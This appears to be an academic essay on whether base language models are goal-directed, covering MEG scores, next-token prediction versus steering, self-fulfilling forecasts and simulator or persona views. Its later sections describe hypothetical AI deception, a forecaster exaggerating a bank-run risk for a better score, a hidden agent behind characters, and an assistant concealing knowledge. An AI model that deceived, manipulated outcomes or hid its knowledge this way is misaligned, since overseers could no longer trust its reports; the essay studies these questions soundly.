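Tokens are the natural choice of actions and the text is the natural choice of outcome, but measuring a language model against its own text makes the result trivial again. MacDermott and colleagues say this "would not be very insightful", since a deterministic policy always gets the maximum score for its own actions. The same problem arises for a random policy. With log p as its utility, the earlier two-token network scores 0.19, the most that any goal could give to a policy of 0.8 and 0.2. This equals the mouse's score, even though the network's utility involves nothing outside its text, such as cheese. During pretraining, the text is fixed in advance, so the network's MEG is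 instead 0 for every utility that depends only on that text.

A more useful outcome would be something the tokens influence other than the tokens themselves, such as whether a program the model writes passes its tests or whether White wins a chess game. The researcher would then have to write down the candidate utilities before looking at the output.

A further problem with base models is that the outcome they favor can change with the context. Suppose a model reads the openings of many stories, half comic and half tragic, and chooses a happy or sad closing sentence for each. If it chose the happy one 80% of the time after both kinds of opening, its MEG for happy endings would be 0.19 per story. If it instead chose the happy one 80% of the time after comic openings and 20% of the time after tragic ones, as a good predictor of stories might, its MEG for happy endings would be 0. Its MEG for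 "the ending should suit the opening" would still be 0.19, but only because that utility depends on the opening as well as the ending.

MacDermott and colleagues allow a goal to vary with the context, noting that a system that takes instructions looks fully goal-directed only if its utility includes the instruction as a variable. But a utility that can depend on the context in any way can set a separate goal for every context, which makes it equivalent to the self-copying reward. For a base model, the result is therefore informative only if there are restrictions on how the goal may vary with the context. Orseau and colleagues restrict this with a small penalty for each change of goal, and limiting the length of the utility would be another way to do it.

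Their method would also need a sensible set of devices to compare goals against. Almost any short goal would beat a list of 405 billion weights. But "it continues text the way people do" mentions no goal and is also short, at least for an observer who already knows how people write. To beat that description, a goal would have to predict something about the model's output that knowledge of human writing doesn't.

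A system's MEG score also depends on the prompts or situations in which it is measured. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. A base model's score on a collection of news articles might be a poor guide to its score on chat transcripts. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a text game but much harder when the outcome depends on real people. And since MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, a low score may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong outcome to look at.

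### The "eye of the beholder" objection

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticize these choices in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's chosen model of it.

Rajcic and Søgaard's case against behavioural measures begins with odd examples. If the grid contains no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting it, so a wandering mouse acts like one that wants cheese. Every policy is also equally good for a stone that can't move, and for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. MEG handles these examples better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. They say its result in the black-hole case depends on how one formalises the example. But if every policy earns the same utility, the only policy in the comparison set is the random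 one, so the score is 0 under any formalisation. They accept that MEG gives 0 when there is no cheese, but object that all behaviour then counts as equally directed at cheese. This is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, because a score of 0 means that the behaviour is no evidence of the goal.

Their objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. A single run fits all of these goals. The best reply is to run more tests. Replacing the cheese with cream cheese, or feeding the mouse beforehand, separates some of the goals, and those that no test in the relevant range could separate give the same predictions in that range. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites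 a theoretical result that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the experimenter can observe everything and design the environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. They add that a system may fail a test because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. More tests will therefore narrow down the candidates, but probably not to one.

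Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other and decide at the same moment. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG's mathematics doesn't permit. The usual game-theoretic methods become unmanageable as the number of options grows. Dividing the episode into short time steps, with each mouse reacting to the other's last move, removes the loop. A researcher can then treat one mouse as part of the other's surroundings, but the score holds only while that mouse keeps behaving the same way. This is a real limitation for a model in conversation with people, though it hardly matters for a base model continuing a fixed document.

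They argue that the objection still applies when we look inside the system. Their main example is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, in which Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model, on mathematics problems. The loss covered every token for some copies and only one random token per sequence for others. Xu and Rivera counted the single-token copies as more goal-directed, by analogy with agents that get a reward in only a few states and have to look far ahead to reach it. They then trained a classifier on the models' activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. It distinguished the two kinds of copy, even on a different set of problems, and placed copies trained on ten tokens in between.

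The analogy is weak for text prediction. The text is already fixed, so a network gains nothing by looking ahead to the one token that is scored. Training on the loss from one random token should, on average, move the weights in the same direction as the full loss, but with more noise. The classifier evidently detected something about how the developers had trained the copies, but it is much less clear that it detected goals.

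Rajcic and Søgaard object to internal measures on more general grounds. The same goal can take different forms in different networks, so a probe (a classifier trained on a network's internals) that works on one network may not work on another. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. Their second objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the system, as with a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow.

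This experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Rajcic and Søgaard draw from it. A network's weights fully determine its behaviour, so they contained the information about its task, and running each network on a few inputs would have revealed it. The probes failed to extract it from the raw weights, but Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of probe they used may be the reason. Other researchers usually probe activations instead, and Arghal and colleagues could recover an approximate goal location from the activations of a language model moving through a grid. If anything, the yellow-seeking mouse is an argument for looking inside, because knowing that it seeks yellow things rather than cheese lets us predict what it will do when someone puts a lemon in the grid.

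Rajcic and Søgaard's central claim is that every measurement depends on the observer's choices. This is true, and Orseau and colleagues made the same point in 2018. But a car's speed also depends on what it is measured against, and two people who agree on that will still get the same number. Likewise, once researchers have agreed on the decisions, outcomes, utilities and model of errors, the MEG of a policy is a matter of fact, and so is whether a goal they chose in advance predicts new behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. The claim that a base model is goal-directed is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the outcome, the contexts and the alternative description used for comparison.

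### When beliefs and drives are both unknown

Smith and colleagues find a different difficulty in deciding whether to label an AI system's statements as deceptive. The intentional stance connects beliefs, desires and actions, and an observer who knows two of them can usually work out the third. An animal's desires are rarely in much doubt, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. A biologist who sees a hungry dog ignore a bowl of food can reasonably conclude that the dog doesn't know it is there. An observer of a language model sees only its actions and has to guess at both its beliefs and its drives, if it has any.

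Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may aim to tell the truth and be mistaken. It may represent the right answer and aim to mislead. Or it may be continuing a text whose writer would plausibly make that mistake. All three explanations fit the sentence equally well, and we can't separate a system's goals from the way it pursues them just by preferring the simplest explanation.

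Smith and colleagues give two reasons why language models are harder than animals in this respect. First, a model's apparent beliefs change easily with the context, and it readily plays a part when given a description of a situation. Second, in a plain conversation there is no clear difference between what a model says and what it does. We might notice that a person who claims not to be hungry keeps going to the fridge. A model that only writes text has no separate actions to compare with its words, so if it contradicts itself, it is hard to say which statement shows what it believes.

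The best reply is that one sentence is not enough evidence, and that researchers can vary a model's situation far more freely than an animal's. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to change the owner's mind. Similarly, a researcher can check whether a model gives Canberra as Australia's capital in a hundred unrelated contexts, then change only what the reader of the text stands to gain from a wrong answer, and see whether the model's errors change with the reader's interests. An explanation that fits one answer by luck will usually fail somewhere in such a series of tests. Giving the model tools also helps, because it can then do things that conflict with what it says.

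Smith and colleagues recommend tests of this kind but doubt that they are sufficient, since changing the situation may also change the model's beliefs or the role it is playing. They accept that even people's beliefs are somewhat indeterminate. Someone who has left a keycard at home, for example, may have no precise belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Base models pose a more serious problem, because combining a hundred replies into one explanation assumes that the same beliefs and drives produced all of them. That may not be true of a network trained to continue the writing of millions of different people.

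## Whether predicting the next token is the model's own goal

A base model continues the writing of millions of people, but in every context it predicts the next token, so prediction is the obvious candidate for a goal of the network's own, whatever the people in the text want. But "its goal is to predict the next token" can mean three different things, and it is easy to defend one meaning and then draw conclusions from another.

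The claim that predicting the next token is a model's own goal can mean that training selected the network for prediction, which is true of any pretrained model. It can also mean that the network's outputs match those of a good predictor, which anyone can check by measuring the loss. Or it can mean that the network acts to make its predictions succeed. The first two can be true without the third. For example, a weather service may hire people for their accuracy and publish accurate forecasts without anyone there seeding clouds to make the predicted rain fall.

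Only the claim that a network acts to make its predictions succeed attributes a goal in the sense that worries people, and it implies distinct behaviour. Such a network would steer text towards whatever is easy to predict, such as boilerplate or long lists, even where people would have written something else. Smith and colleagues draw a similar distinction between kinds of deception. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it is in danger, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. A network that steers text would be like the poker player, because it would output a token for the sake of what the token leads to.

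### What pretraining rewards

Suppose that after a certain context in the training data, the next token is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. X begins a list of lottery numbers, and Y begins a legal notice that appears in thousands of documents. The network's loss on the rest of the passage is 40 bits after X and only 5 bits after Y. A network that aimed at low total loss might seem to have a reason to favour Y.

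A forecast that gives X and Y their real frequencies, 0.6 and 0.4, has an average loss on that token of −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits. A forecast that puts 0.9 on Y has an average loss of −0.6 log₂ 0.1 − 0.4 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 2.05 bits. The table adds the loss on later tokens, first for text that people wrote and then for text the network generates by sampling from its own forecast.

| Average loss in bits | Honest forecast (0.4 on Y) | Steering forecast (0.9 on Y) |
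|---|---|---|
| Human text, this token | 0.97 | 2.05 |
| Human text, later tokens | 26 | 26 |
| Human text, total | 26.97 | 28.05 |
| Own text, this token | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Own text, later tokens | 26 | 8.5 |
| Own text, total | 26.97 | 8.97 |

On human text, X appears six times in ten whatever the network predicts, so the later loss is the same in both columns and steering only increases the loss. Gradient descent will therefore push the probability of Y back towards 0.4. Steering would reduce the loss on the network's own text by 18 bits, but pretraining on human text doesn't measure that reduction.

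The essay *I don't think language models will take actions to make future tokens easier to predict* argues against the suggestion that a language model has an incentive to persuade people to train it on more data with more computing power, since that would lower its loss. During training, a prediction never influences what the network observes next, so training can't select for that kind of influence.

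In *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), the pseudonymous writer janus calls a system consequence-blind if it chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. Janus applies the term to the training goal, and warns that a network may not learn what that goal suggests.

This warning matters because a network that aimed at low loss, and represented its training text as fixed, would also give Y a probability of 0.4, as would a network with no aims. Good predictions in pretraining are therefore no evidence for steering, but they don't rule it out, because a network could predict human text accurately and steer only when the context looks like its own output. To do this, it would have to distinguish the two. janus reports from experience that larger models often do recognise generated text, though a commenter on the essay was sceptical and asked for examples. Pretraining would not reward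 a network for combining that recognition with steering, so if this happened, it would be a by-product of how the network generalises.

### Preparing for later tokens

Pretraining does reward a network for preparing for later text, which is easy to confuse with steering. At each position in a text, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers called hidden states. Through a mechanism called attention, its computations at later positions read the hidden states from earlier ones. If the network predicts badly at position 20, the training program can therefore also adjust what the weights computed at positions 1 to 19. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position j and θᵢ for the weights as the network used them at position i, the full gradient is:

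Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms where j is greater than i reward early computation that is useful later. janus gives the example of a network that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and immediately retrieves the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is".

A network may also anticipate later text only because doing so helps predict the current token. For example, working out how the opponent would reply helps predict a strong player's next chess move.

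In a comment on the essay, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld describes a toy model that separates preparation from steering. A shared component reads an input, one component uses its output to predict a first item, and another uses its output and the true first item to predict a second. Suppose the input is 10, the first item is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second is the eleventh, 89. The first predictor could help the second by answering 55.0000000000034, which includes the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that the second only has to add 34 and 55. Training won't produce this trick, because the second predictor receives the true 55, not the first one's answer. Training also won't push the first predictor towards answers that would make the second item easier to predict. The shared component, however, serves both predictions, so if its capacity is limited, training will make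 it trade some accuracy on one for accuracy on the other.

Another commenter asked whether a network with unlimited capacity would still sacrifice accuracy on the next token. Oesterheld thought it wouldn't, and the math supports him. A document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so if the text is fixed, the probabilities that are best for the whole document are also best for each token. The sacrifice comes from limited computation, and it can occur even if the network has no preference for later tokens.

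In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much language models prepare for later tokens. They compared two explanations of why hidden states contain information about later text. In "pre-caching", the network computes things that don't help with the current token because they will help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps with the current token, and this happens to help later as well. They trained ordinary networks and "myopic" ones, for which they removed the gradient terms that run from later losses to earlier hidden states. A myopic network can still read its earlier hidden states, but training no longer shapes them for later use.

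They first built a task that practically required pre-caching. The network received a series of random numbers. At each position, it usually had to output the current number, but with probability p it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, so it helps to calculate each sine when its number arrives. With p at 0.3, the ordinary network's normalised error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary network still did far better with p at 0.01 (0.096 against 1.10), when any given sine had only about a 10% chance of being needed.

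The difference was much smaller with real text. The networks used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and were trained on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens.

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Can't read earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Myopic, but reads the ordinary network's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |

Reading earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 for the ordinary network and by 1.93 for the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit. According to the estimate in the last row, preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary network's loss on the current token by only about 0.02.

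Wu and colleagues further trained Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, using either ordinary or myopic training. Among models with at least 70 million weights, myopic training hurt performance more in larger models. Some of this harm may come from disrupting computations the models had learned in ordinary pretraining. But janus reports the same trend, without publishing figures, from informal experiments that trained networks of 117 million to 1.5 billion weights in both ways. Researchers who examine the internals of larger models have also reported cases of the models planning ahead.

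Wu and colleagues describe the larger models as "planning for the future". That phrase is accurate if it means preparing for text that will arrive anyway. All the networks in the experiment read fixed text, so the results are not evidence that models steer the text.

### When the forecast affects the text

The argument from fixed text no longer applies when a network's outputs affect what it later trains on. janus points out that a growing share of training text comes from language models and considers it unclear what a model should output when it is partly predicting itself.

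In the lottery example, at least, the effect is mild. Suppose that half of the new training text comes from an old model that put 0.9 on Y, and half from people, who write Y 40% of the time. A network trained on the mixture will put 0.65 on Y. If its output makes up half of the next round's text, the probability falls to 0.525, and it approaches 0.4 over further rounds. Each round of training takes its text as fixed, so the network copies any steering already in the text but adds none. If all of the text came from the model, the probability would stay where it started instead of moving toward 0.4. Selection would favor steering if developers compared several finished models by their loss on text that the models had influenced, and kept the one with the lowest loss.

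Reinforcement learning on whole samples changes the incentives more directly, because a high score for the text strengthens every choice that led to it, including the choice of Y. If the score were low loss on the network's own text, the network would learn to pick Y, as the table shows. Developers normally score something else, such as correct answers or the preferences of human raters, so a fine-tuned model would learn to steer towards those. The fact that an assistant steers its conversations is therefore not evidence that its goal is prediction.

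Forecasts can also influence the events they predict. LessWrong's page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely to come true because someone makes it. It lists Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a prediction machine whose answers can bring about what they predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied such forecasts mathematically. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which honesty gets the best average score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Next-token loss with its sign reversed is one of these rules. They then let the forecast affect the outcome. If a newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, readers react, and the real probability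 becomes:

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest in this setting if it is still right after readers react to it, so that f(p) = p. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and there are three here, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecasts compare as follows, with losses in bits:

| Published forecast | Real probability of a run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
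| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.36 |

Publishing a forecast of about 0.97 gives the lowest possible loss. An AI that chose its forecasts for their effect on its score would therefore be steering in the full sense. It would exaggerate the probability of a bank run and make one nearly certain, although it could have honestly published 0.1 and left the bank fairly safe.

A system that only learns from outcomes behaves differently. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and uses that frequency as its next forecast. Starting from 0.5, the forecasts fall towards 0.1, and starting from 0.7, they rise towards 0.9. The newspaper settles on an honest forecast without comparing the possible results. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that repeated gradient descent leads to fixed points or close to them, while under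 fairly mild assumptions the forecasts with the best scores are almost never fixed points. So even where forecasts influence events, ordinary training tends to produce self-fulfilling predictions, and a system would need something beyond that training to exaggerate its forecasts for a better score.

The outcome can still be bad, since a forecast of 0.9 is honest but disastrous for the bank. The machine can also reach such an outcome without self-awareness. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which operators keep asking Demski's machine the same question, and the machine takes its previous answer into account each time until it happens to reach one that no longer changes. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considers a version of the machine that has the Predict-O-Matic in its model of the world but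 doesn't identify it with itself.

Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events, and constructed rules that avoid this for yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point when there are two outcomes, but proved that this is impossible with more than two, and a language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of possible tokens.

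Forecasters can instead say what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing then keeps cases low, while any lower forecast leads to many cases, so no single forecast can be right. A forecaster who predicts few cases with distancing and many without it is right either way. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules still fail in general for such forecasts, because a forecaster can influence which response people choose and may get a better score from the one whose results are easier to predict.

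Most of this remains hypothetical for a base model, because its training doesn't involve showing each forecast to an audience and scoring it on their reaction. The results matter more for anyone who plans to train a predictor on the consequences of its own published forecasts.

### A description or a mechanism

People who argue about this on AI safety forums often mean different things by "goal". Some mean a behavioural objective, and others mean a criterion inside the network. The essay *No, really, it predicts next tokens* takes an extreme position. It argues that training optimised every part of the network to predict tokens, so the network only predicts, though characters in the text may have goals. Suppose someone threatens to shut the network down forever unless its next token is "no", but the character would respond with pop song lyrics. According to the essay, the network would output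 the lyrics, even if it somehow contained the knowledge that doing so would end its existence.

A commenter tried this on ChatGPT and GPT-4, telling them to answer everything with the lyrics of that song and then making the threat. The models gave in and answered "no" about two-thirds of the time. Other commenters, including the essay's author, replied that the models might have read the threat as a new instruction, that the character might not want to be shut down, or that giving in is the usual punchline in such a scene. Any of these may be right, but if every possible answer can count as what the character would have said, then the claim that the network always stays in character predicts nothing, and the same is true of a reward copied from a system's behaviour. The test also used fine-tuned assistants, while the essay is mainly about pretraining.

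The essay also argues that any goal outside the characters could affect behaviour only by making the output deviate from the best prediction, which training would have penalised. This argument works for contexts like those in the training data, but it doesn't cover a deviation that appears only in unusual contexts or generated text, because training never measured the loss there. A footnote in the essay makes a more modest claim, that such a deviation is unlikely when developers train the whole network together on fixed data, and that this is less certain for networks trained through interaction with the world.

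One critic replied that some predictions require real search. On this view, a system that reliably names the best move in a chess position must do something like planning internally, and the aims of that planning could be almost anything because the loss doesn't specify them. The critic is right about the loss, but training still constrains the aims. If a search made predictions on the training text worse, gradient descent would tend to weaken it or change how the network used its results. The aims must therefore at least produce good predictions on that text, and they are unconstrained only beyond it. The essay's author answered that any such planning belongs to the character. This may be true of a chess player in the text, but applying it to every search found in the network would be only a choice of words.

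A base model can accurately be described as predicting the next token, and this description fits every context, while no more specific goal does. But it doesn't help much in judging whether the output will be safe, because the model predicts equally well when it continues a nurse's notes and a fraudster's emails. The claim that prediction is the model's own goal is much stronger, because it concerns the model's inner workings. It requires the network to represent its own predictive success, or a proxy for it, and to choose outputs by how they affect that success or proxy. Neither low loss nor preparation for later tokens shows that the network does this.

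A researcher could test for steering by training two small networks, each on its own set of invented texts. The sets would be the same except for what follows Y. Y would follow a certain context 40% of the time in both sets, but the text after it would be predictable in only one. Both networks would then write freely at a temperature of 1, since a lower temperature favours X whether or not a network steers. If the networks only predict, both should write Y in that context about 40% of the time. If the network trained on predictable text after Y wrote Y clearly more often, and this happened again with freshly trained networks, that would be evidence of steering.

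## One network, many characters

A base model may write a plea for more troops when it continues a general's speech, and an argument for bringing them all home when it continues a pacifist's reply. The simulator view attributes these goals to the characters in the text, which would explain why the text sounds purposeful even if the network has no goal of its own. On this view, the network is only a rule for continuing text, and it produces the general and the pacifist in the same way.

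*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) takes its vocabulary from a 2022 essay by janus, which called the network's prediction rule a simulator and the things it produces simulacra. Marks and colleagues describe one version of this view, in which the network is like the laws of physics. Those laws don't use people as puppets. They govern both a burglar trying to escape and the officer trying to catch her, but we don't attribute either goal to the laws. They also govern things without goals, such as rocks, and a base model likewise continues text that contains nobody with a goal, such as bus timetables.

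### The forecast as a weighted average

Suppose that several characters could have written the text so far. A good forecast of the next token then averages their forecasts, giving more weight to the characters that fit the text better:

P(token | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(token | character, text)

The sum runs over the characters. The first factor, called the posterior, is the probability that a given character is the writer. The second is the probability that this character would write the token next. After each new token, Bayes' rule multiplies each character's posterior by the probability that the character gave that token, then rescales the posteriors so they add up to 1.

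For example, a text might contain one person's repeated orders about a door, each either "open" or "shut". That person is equally likely to be a porter, who wants the door open and says "open" with probability 0.9, or a guard, who wants it shut and says "open" with probability 0.1.

| Words so far | Weight on the porter | Forecast for "open" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| open | 0.90 | 0.82 |
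| open, open | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| open, shut | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a program samples text from this forecast, both words are equally likely to come first, but whichever does is then more likely to come next. The resulting texts have the same statistics as if a coin toss had chosen either the porter or the guard to write each whole text, although the program never makes such a choice. About 93% of ten-word texts contain at least eight of the same word, compared with about 11% if the program tossed a coin for every word.

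Nearly every run therefore settles on one character's aim, but no single ranking of outcomes describes the network. The ranking "open is better than shut" fits the porter's runs but not the guard's. It predicts the words no better than chance over all the runs, so its MEG score is 0. Indifference doesn't fit either, since an indifferent speaker would have no reason to keep repeating the first word.

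How firmly a run settles on one character depends on how often speakers change in the training text. In the example they never change, so after ten more "open"s than "shut"s the odds favour the porter by about 3.5 billion to 1, and it would take ten extra "shut"s to bring them back to even. Suppose instead that the other person has a 1% chance of taking over before each word after the first. Two "shut"s in a row then bring the odds back to about even, however many "open"s came before, and a third makes the guard the favourite by about 9 to 1. Speakers change often in real text, with its new chapters, replies and quotations, so a base model's characters can disappear quickly.

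The formula alone doesn't show that a network contains characters. Anyone can rewrite a forecast as an average of other forecasts, and the initial 0.5 could come from one speaker who tosses coins. The formula becomes informative when we can predict how a long text will go by assuming a few characters with stable habits.

### Inferring who wrote the text

Andreas built his invented encyclopedia from an explicit mixture of this kind. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without labeling the articles by type of author.

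A simple classifier could then identify the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal numbers at the fifth token of a new article. This shows that the network's internal state contained information about the author, but not that the network used that information when generating text. To test whether it did, Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first type of author. Of the text it then generated, 89% matched that type, and the rest matched the authors who believed everything.

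This experiment is easy to interpret because Andreas knew that the text came from three kinds of author. Amazon reviews are a more realistic case, since the reviewers disagree with one another but each review usually takes one attitude to the product. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on the text of 82 million reviews, without the star ratings. A single internal unit predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. But tone is a small part of character, and this result doesn't show that networks represent anything as detailed as a plan.

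Prompts can change the accuracy of a model's answers as well as their tone. Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions. The model could therefore produce more correct answers than it did with the ordinary prompt, and the apparent author affected whether it produced them. With the professor prompt, 42% of the answers were still wrong, presumably in part because the model's weights didn't contain the correct ones.

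Andreas also gives an example of text with no apparent coherent author. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was given a sentence whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. It added that she always made it for them as a child. Andreas treats such errors as failures to infer the author's state or to use it. This explanation is plausible, but if coherent text counts as successful simulation and incoherent text as failed simulation, no text could be evidence against the view.

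Marks and colleagues suggest a way to test this. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may have believed the claim too, or may have chosen the number for some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. In their account, only the last possibility counts against the idea that the author is trying to portray a character. For a base model, the test is to look for errors that serve a common purpose in unrelated texts.

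### Role play without a player

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a model differs from an actor who has studied a part. In the game, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When a language model answers the questions, it keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones without settling on an object at the start. Each answer rules out some objects and leaves many others possible.

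A player can check this by giving up, asking for the object, and then having the program generate the answer again. The model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers, whereas a model that had chosen its object at the start would name the same one each time. The check needs a temperature above zero, because a program that always picks the most likely token would repeat its answer whether or not the model had chosen anything. Shanahan and colleagues note that one could make a model commit to an object, for instance by having it write the object in notes that the player can't see.

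They argue that a model plays its roles in the same way, without first choosing one character to perform. At any point, many characters fit the conversation, and each new line narrows the range. They call this a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over them. They take no position on whether the network represents each character separately.

Shanahan and colleagues' strongest claim is that the simulator, meaning the base model together with the sampling program and interface, has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". They argue that when a user tricks a chatbot into making threats, the threats come from another character, which the model can produce because its training text contains threatening people and villainous machines. On this view, people who think the threats show what the model is really like are mistaken.

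The game supports only part of this claim. It shows that a model can play a role without committing to the details. It doesn't show that nothing behind the role has a goal, since a human swindler can also improvise an answer and keep it consistent. That stronger claim rests mostly on the training task, which rewards a network for matching many writers but not for pursuing an aim that none of them had.

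The view leads to useful tests of why a model gives a false answer. Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating the answer many times. The answers should vary widely if the model is making something up, but stay much the same if it is playing an honest character with wrong information. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might keep naming France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion.

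A deceptive character may also repeat itself, but what it says should depend on what its listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a base model playing a dishonest car dealer. The dealer should lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age, so an investigator who plays both buyers can catch the deception. This test identifies the character's aim, but it would give the same result if the network had its own aim that happened to agree with the dealer's.

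Shanahan and colleagues' paper is about base models, and they say that fine-tuning may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. They also point out that the distinction matters less once a model can send emails or use a bank account. A person defrauded by a model has still lost money, even if the model was only playing a fraudster.

### What might be behind the characters

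Marks and colleagues apply the same idea to assistants. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches the network many possible characters, and fine-tuning makes some versions of the Assistant more likely than others. Fine-tuning therefore mainly changes the weights in the formula. In a strict version of this idea, each training example is further evidence about who the Assistant is, but Marks and colleagues think this version claims more than current findings support.

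Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security holes in simple programs. Its replies then included wishes to harm humans in conversations unrelated to programming. To explain this result, Marks and colleagues argue that training on unrequested security holes makes a malicious or sarcastic Assistant more likely.

This explanation came after the result, and the persona selection model might also have explained the opposite result, since many people who write insecure code are merely careless. A follow-up comparison is stronger evidence. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on essentially the same code no longer had the broad effect. This fits the explanation, because writing insecure code on request is weak evidence about the writer's character.

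Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the system might have goals. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities, mostly with fine-tuned assistants in mind. Applied to a base model, they lead to different predictions:

| Where the goals might be | What this predicts for a base model |
|---|---|
| An agent behind all the characters | Texts on unrelated subjects sometimes depart from what people would write, in ways that serve one aim |
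| A router that picks characters | Each character is believable, but some appear more often than the context warrants |
| A character playing another character | A swindler's friendly manner disappears when the victim leaves the room |
| An implied author or a narrative | The same kind-hearted hero fares worse in a tragedy than in a comedy |
| Only the characters, run by a neutral engine | Characters appear about as often as the context warrants, and the network's errors serve no common aim |

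Marks and colleagues call the agent behind the characters a "shoggoth", after a popular picture of a tentacled monster wearing a mask. They compare it to an actor who plays Hamlet and makes him call for higher pay for actors, except that the shoggoth's aims need not be human. Nobody could predict such a system's behaviour from the character alone, because the agent could override the character.

A base model can be a neutral engine even if the text it produces involves an actor or an author behind the character. People in real text pretend to be other people, and novels have authors who arrange for their characters to suffer. A good predictor has to allow for both, which the formula can do by summing over authors, each with a cast of characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a helpful AI gradually becomes corrupt, as the hero of the television series *Breaking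 Bad* does. The corruption comes from the kind of story the network is continuing and not from any plan of the character's, so questioning the character while it is still helpful would give no warning.

A router, by contrast, changes the weight given to each character but not how the character behaves. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to keep users engaged. It might keep a stock of characters, estimate whether the user is getting bored, and switch characters when boredom is likely. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted to.

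In their other example, a character named Alice knows about events up to 2025, and another named Bob knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone asks about the Olympics. Bob's denial would be honest, but the system would still be concealing what it knows, and a test that looks for a lying character would miss this.

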